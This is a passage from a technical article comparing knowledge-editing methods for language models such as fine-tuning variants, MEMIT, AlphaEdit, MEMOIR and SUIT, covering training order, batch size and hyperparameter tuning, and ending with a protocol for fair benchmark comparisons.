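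FT-L stayed at zero because of a separate fault, which is that it learns only from the last token of the answer, whereas FT-M learns from every token. RoseLoRA trains too few parameters to gain much. Anyone who had tested the order only on FT-L and RoseLoRA would have concluded that it hardly matters.

To see what went wrong, the researchers split 1,000 edits into five blocks and tracked FT-M's success on each. At the end of depth-first training, success from the first block to the last was 51%, 71%, 76%, 86% and 96%. The model had learned the early edits and then lost many of them. After five breadth-first passes, success was between 97% and 99% on every block.

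A toy model with two edits shows why repeated passes help. Let w be the trained weights and let a and b be the edits' inputs, both of length 1 with a cosine of 0.5 between them. Both outputs, w·a and w·b, should equal 1. Starting from w = 0, fitting a exactly and then b exactly leaves b correct but moves a's output to 1.25. A second pass over both edits cuts that error from 0.25 to 0.0625, and each further pass divides it by four. Depth-first training makes only one pass, so spending longer on each edit doesn't remove the 0.25 error.

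Changing the order did not protect general ability. The unedited LLaMA3-8B scores 57.3, well above FT-M's 39.3, and on Mistral-7B the breadth-first order lowered FT-M's score from 18.1 to 15.6. Larger batches helped much more, raising FT-M's general ability on ZsRE above AdaLoRA's while slightly reducing generalization. Yang and colleagues attribute this to steadier gradients, since averaging over many edits cancels some of the noise in each. But larger batches also mean fewer weight updates, which could also explain the improvement. A run with the number of updates held fixed would separate the two explanations.

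LocFT-BF is fine-tuning with larger batches and a location chosen by a search over 160 options. It had the highest edit success on all nine combinations of model and data set in its paper's main comparison, which measured general ability but not locality. When Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, LocFT-BF had higher edit success than AlphaEdit (99.77 against 80.33) but lower locality (1.87 against 15.80).

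### Training data as part of the tuning

Gangadhar and Stratos (2024), in *Model Editing by Standard Fine-Tuning*, had already brought fine-tuning level with MEMIT by changing what it trains on. They trained GPT-J on 10,000 edits together, so the depth-first problem did not arise. On CounterFact, the harmonic mean of edit success, generalization and locality rose in three steps:

| Training | CounterFact score |
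| --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 52.8 |
| Loss on the answer only, not the prompt | 54.3 |
| Plus 15 copies of each edit with random text in front | 63.7 |
| Plus 20 random unedited facts per edit | 86.5 |
| MEMIT, for comparison | 85.8 |

On ZsRE, the first change alone raised the score from 44.8 to 58.3, past MEMIT's 50.8.

These comparisons aren't fully equal either. Gangadhar and Stratos copied MEMIT's scores from the MEMIT paper, and the unedited facts came from the benchmark's own training split, which MEMIT did not use. They did add similar facts for one compared method, SWEA⊕OS, which is given the subject of each edit, but its locality rose only from 79.0 to 79.4.

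Their best version also damaged the model's writing. Fluency, which measures how little generated text repeats itself, fell from 622 to 352. Adding Wikipedia text to the training raised fluency to 609 but lowered the editing score to 84.8, just below MEMIT's.

The same kind of inequality can hurt a new method. LocFT-BF's generalization score on CounterFact was 33.2 with LLaMA3-8B, behind MEMIT's 48.5. MEMIT trains with random prefixes, and CounterFact's rephrasings also put irrelevant text before the prompt. When Yang and colleagues gave LocFT-BF five such prefixes per edit, it scored 50.9. Rerunning the method in another software library raised the original 33.2 to 71.5. Yang and colleagues suggest that low-level differences are responsible, such as whether the loss is averaged over tokens or examples. A ten-point gap between methods from different codebases is therefore weak evidence that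 one method generalizes better.

### When edits arrive one at a time

One objection to breadth-first training is that it changes the task, because it needs all the edits at the start, whereas a deployed model may have to make each correction as it arrives. *HiEdit* (2026) makes 8,000 edits one by one and describes this as more practical than batches of 20 or 100. Jeong and colleagues, who use breadth-first training, say that it is not online editing.

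Yang and colleagues answer that real edits rarely arrive one at a time, and that a user can store them. A real-time system can add each new edit to the stored set and train again. If some delay is acceptable, the user can collect edits and train on them in small batches.

Their timings allow a rough check. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per ZsRE edit on LLaMA3-8B, and AlphaEdit took 12.31. If retraining time grows in proportion to the number of stored edits, retraining after the 3,000th edit takes about 14 minutes, while AlphaEdit adds that edit in 12 seconds. Over all 3,000 edits, retraining after each one would take 14 days and retraining after every hundredth would take three and a half hours, while AlphaEdit would take about ten hours. Retraining is therefore a workable answer for a user who can wait for a batch and is allowed to keep old edits, but a much less convincing one for a user who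 needs every correction within seconds.

If one method may store and revisit edits, the methods compared with it should be allowed to do the same. MEMIT can write thousands of facts at once, so a test that trains LocFT-BF on 3,000 edits together but gives MEMIT batches of 100 reflects differences in access to the edits as well as differences between the methods. Sequential editing need not put formula-based methods at a disadvantage. In their work on sequential locate-then-edit methods, Liu and colleagues give a sequential algorithm that is exactly equivalent to batch editing. The algorithm must compute every edit's key and intended change from the original weights, and the equivalence is guaranteed only for one edited layer or for several with independent objectives. *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, a 2026 conference talk, likewise concludes that all the editing methods are competitive once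 their sequential updates match a one-time edit.

### What recent papers do

*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor that writes each edit to a small part of an added layer. Its appendix is unusually clear about where the settings came from.

| Method | Settings |
| --- | --- |
| GRACE | Best of three radii: 1, 3 and 10 |
| WISE | From the WISE paper, with 30 training steps instead of 70 on LLaMA-3 |
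| AlphaEdit | From the AlphaEdit paper; LLaMA-3 values reused on LLaMA-2 and Mistral |
| MEMIT | λ of 15,000 and layers 4–8 on all LLaMA and Mistral models |
| Fine-tuning | Learning rate of 0.0005, 50 steps per edit |
| MEMOIR | Activation threshold of 0.40, 0.45 or 0.46, depending on the model |

The LLaMA-2 and Mistral scores for five baselines are copied from the WISE paper, so the search over radii presumably covers only the other models.

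The fine-tuning baseline looks faulty even on a single edit. Its edit success on LLaMA-3 was 0.49 after one edit, with no later training to overwrite it. Fifty steps should be enough to learn one short answer, so the learning rate, the loss or some limit on the weights was probably wrong. After 1,000 edits, MEMOIR averaged 0.93 across edit success, generalization and locality, and the next best method, GRACE, averaged 0.79. MEMOIR may well keep that lead over better-tuned baselines, but the experiments don't test this.

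*SUIT* instead gives one configuration to a family of methods. ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and several relatives share a KL weight and weight decay, and AlphaEdit and SUIT share a null-space threshold of 0.02 and an L2 coefficient of 10. For each of SUIT's own two settings, the paper searches nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The best scores for GPT-J and Qwen2.5 match the main results after rounding, which suggests that the search used the same edits as the main evaluation.

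This search can't explain SUIT's lead, because SUIT beat AlphaEdit easily even at its worst threshold. On GPT-J, SUIT's combined score was between 82.5 and 84.7 at all nine energy thresholds, while AlphaEdit scored 73.0. On Qwen2.5, SUIT scored between 85.0 and 86.1, and AlphaEdit scored 67.8. The comparison doesn't show how much AlphaEdit would gain from a search of its own. It would need about 12 points on GPT-J and 18 on Qwen2.5 to catch up, and raising its L2 coefficient from 1 to 10 changed edit success by more than that in some of the experiments by Ren and colleagues.

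### Defaults, shared settings and equal budgets

Comparing methods at their default settings suits a reader who has no labelled edits and will run the code unchanged. It also prevents a researcher from tuning a competing method badly, whether deliberately or not. But defaults can be poor on a new model. AlphaEdit scored zero on Qwen2.5-7B in the experiments by Jeong and colleagues, which used the EasyEdit configuration. With the shared configuration in *SUIT*, its edit success was 97.1 after 1,000 CounterFact edits to the same model. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 edits, which may explain the whole difference. Running both configurations for 3,000 edits would show whether it does.

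Shared settings are best for isolating a new component. SUIT uses AlphaEdit's update formula with different keys and values, so holding the formula's settings fixed shows what the new vectors contribute at those settings. But a setting that suits one method can handicap another, and not every setting is shared, since SUIT doesn't use the KL weight or weight decay that the other methods have in common.

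Giving each method the same search budget shows which one is best for someone who will tune it. This takes more compute, and the researcher still chooses the ranges to search. It also would not have fixed fine-tuning's poor results, because nobody would have included the training order in the search.

The result can also depend on the size of the budget. Imagine that a tester runs 20 random configurations of each of two methods. Method A scores 80 every time. Method B scores 90 in four configurations and 60 in the other 16. The expected best score from n of these configurations is:

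| Configurations tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Method B | 66 | 71 | 75 | 82 | 89 |

A is the better choice for a user who can do only three runs, and B is better for one who can do five. A paper that reports only the tuned scores, 80 and 90, does not show that B is far more sensitive.

Methods tuned over the same number of configurations can use very different amounts of compute. At the speeds Yang and colleagues measured, LocFT-BF can make the same edits with about 45 configurations in the time AlphaEdit needs for one. Counting configurations favours slow methods and counting GPU-hours favours fast ones, so it helps to plot the scores against both.

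### A protocol for comparisons

1. Give every method the same access to the edits. If one may store them and train on them together, all may. A separate test can cover edits that arrive singly and that no method may revisit.
2. Check each baseline before tuning it. It should learn a single edit almost every time and come close to a published score under the published conditions. After a long sequence, score old and new edits separately to catch overwriting.
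3. Match the data preparation. Random prefixes, extra facts and end-of-text tokens should go to every method that can use them. Yang and colleagues did this with the end-of-text token.
4. Fix one budget, such as 20 configurations per method including the default, or the same number of GPU-hours. Count layer searches and the training of editor networks towards it. Take each method's ranges from its published values, by the same rule.
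5. Use the same held-out edits, edit orders, scoring code and selection rule for every method, then rerun each winner on fresh edits.
6. Plot the expected best score against the budget, as in the example above. The tuning scores are good enough for the shape of the curve, but the final ranking should come from the fresh edits.
7. Print the default and tuned scores side by side, along with the spread over the configurations. A small gain from tuning is evidence of low sensitivity only if the default score leaves room to improve and the search was wide enough to find something better.

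When two scores trade off against each other, the tester can tune the rival method until it matches on one score and then compare the other. Jeong and colleagues did this with a simpler training loss that also stops at a threshold. They varied its penalty weights until its generalization was 46.20, close to KLOD's 47.37. Its locality was then 37.50, about seven points below KLOD's 44.75. KLOD's lead over LocFT-BF, which had a locality of 1.87, is about 43 points.
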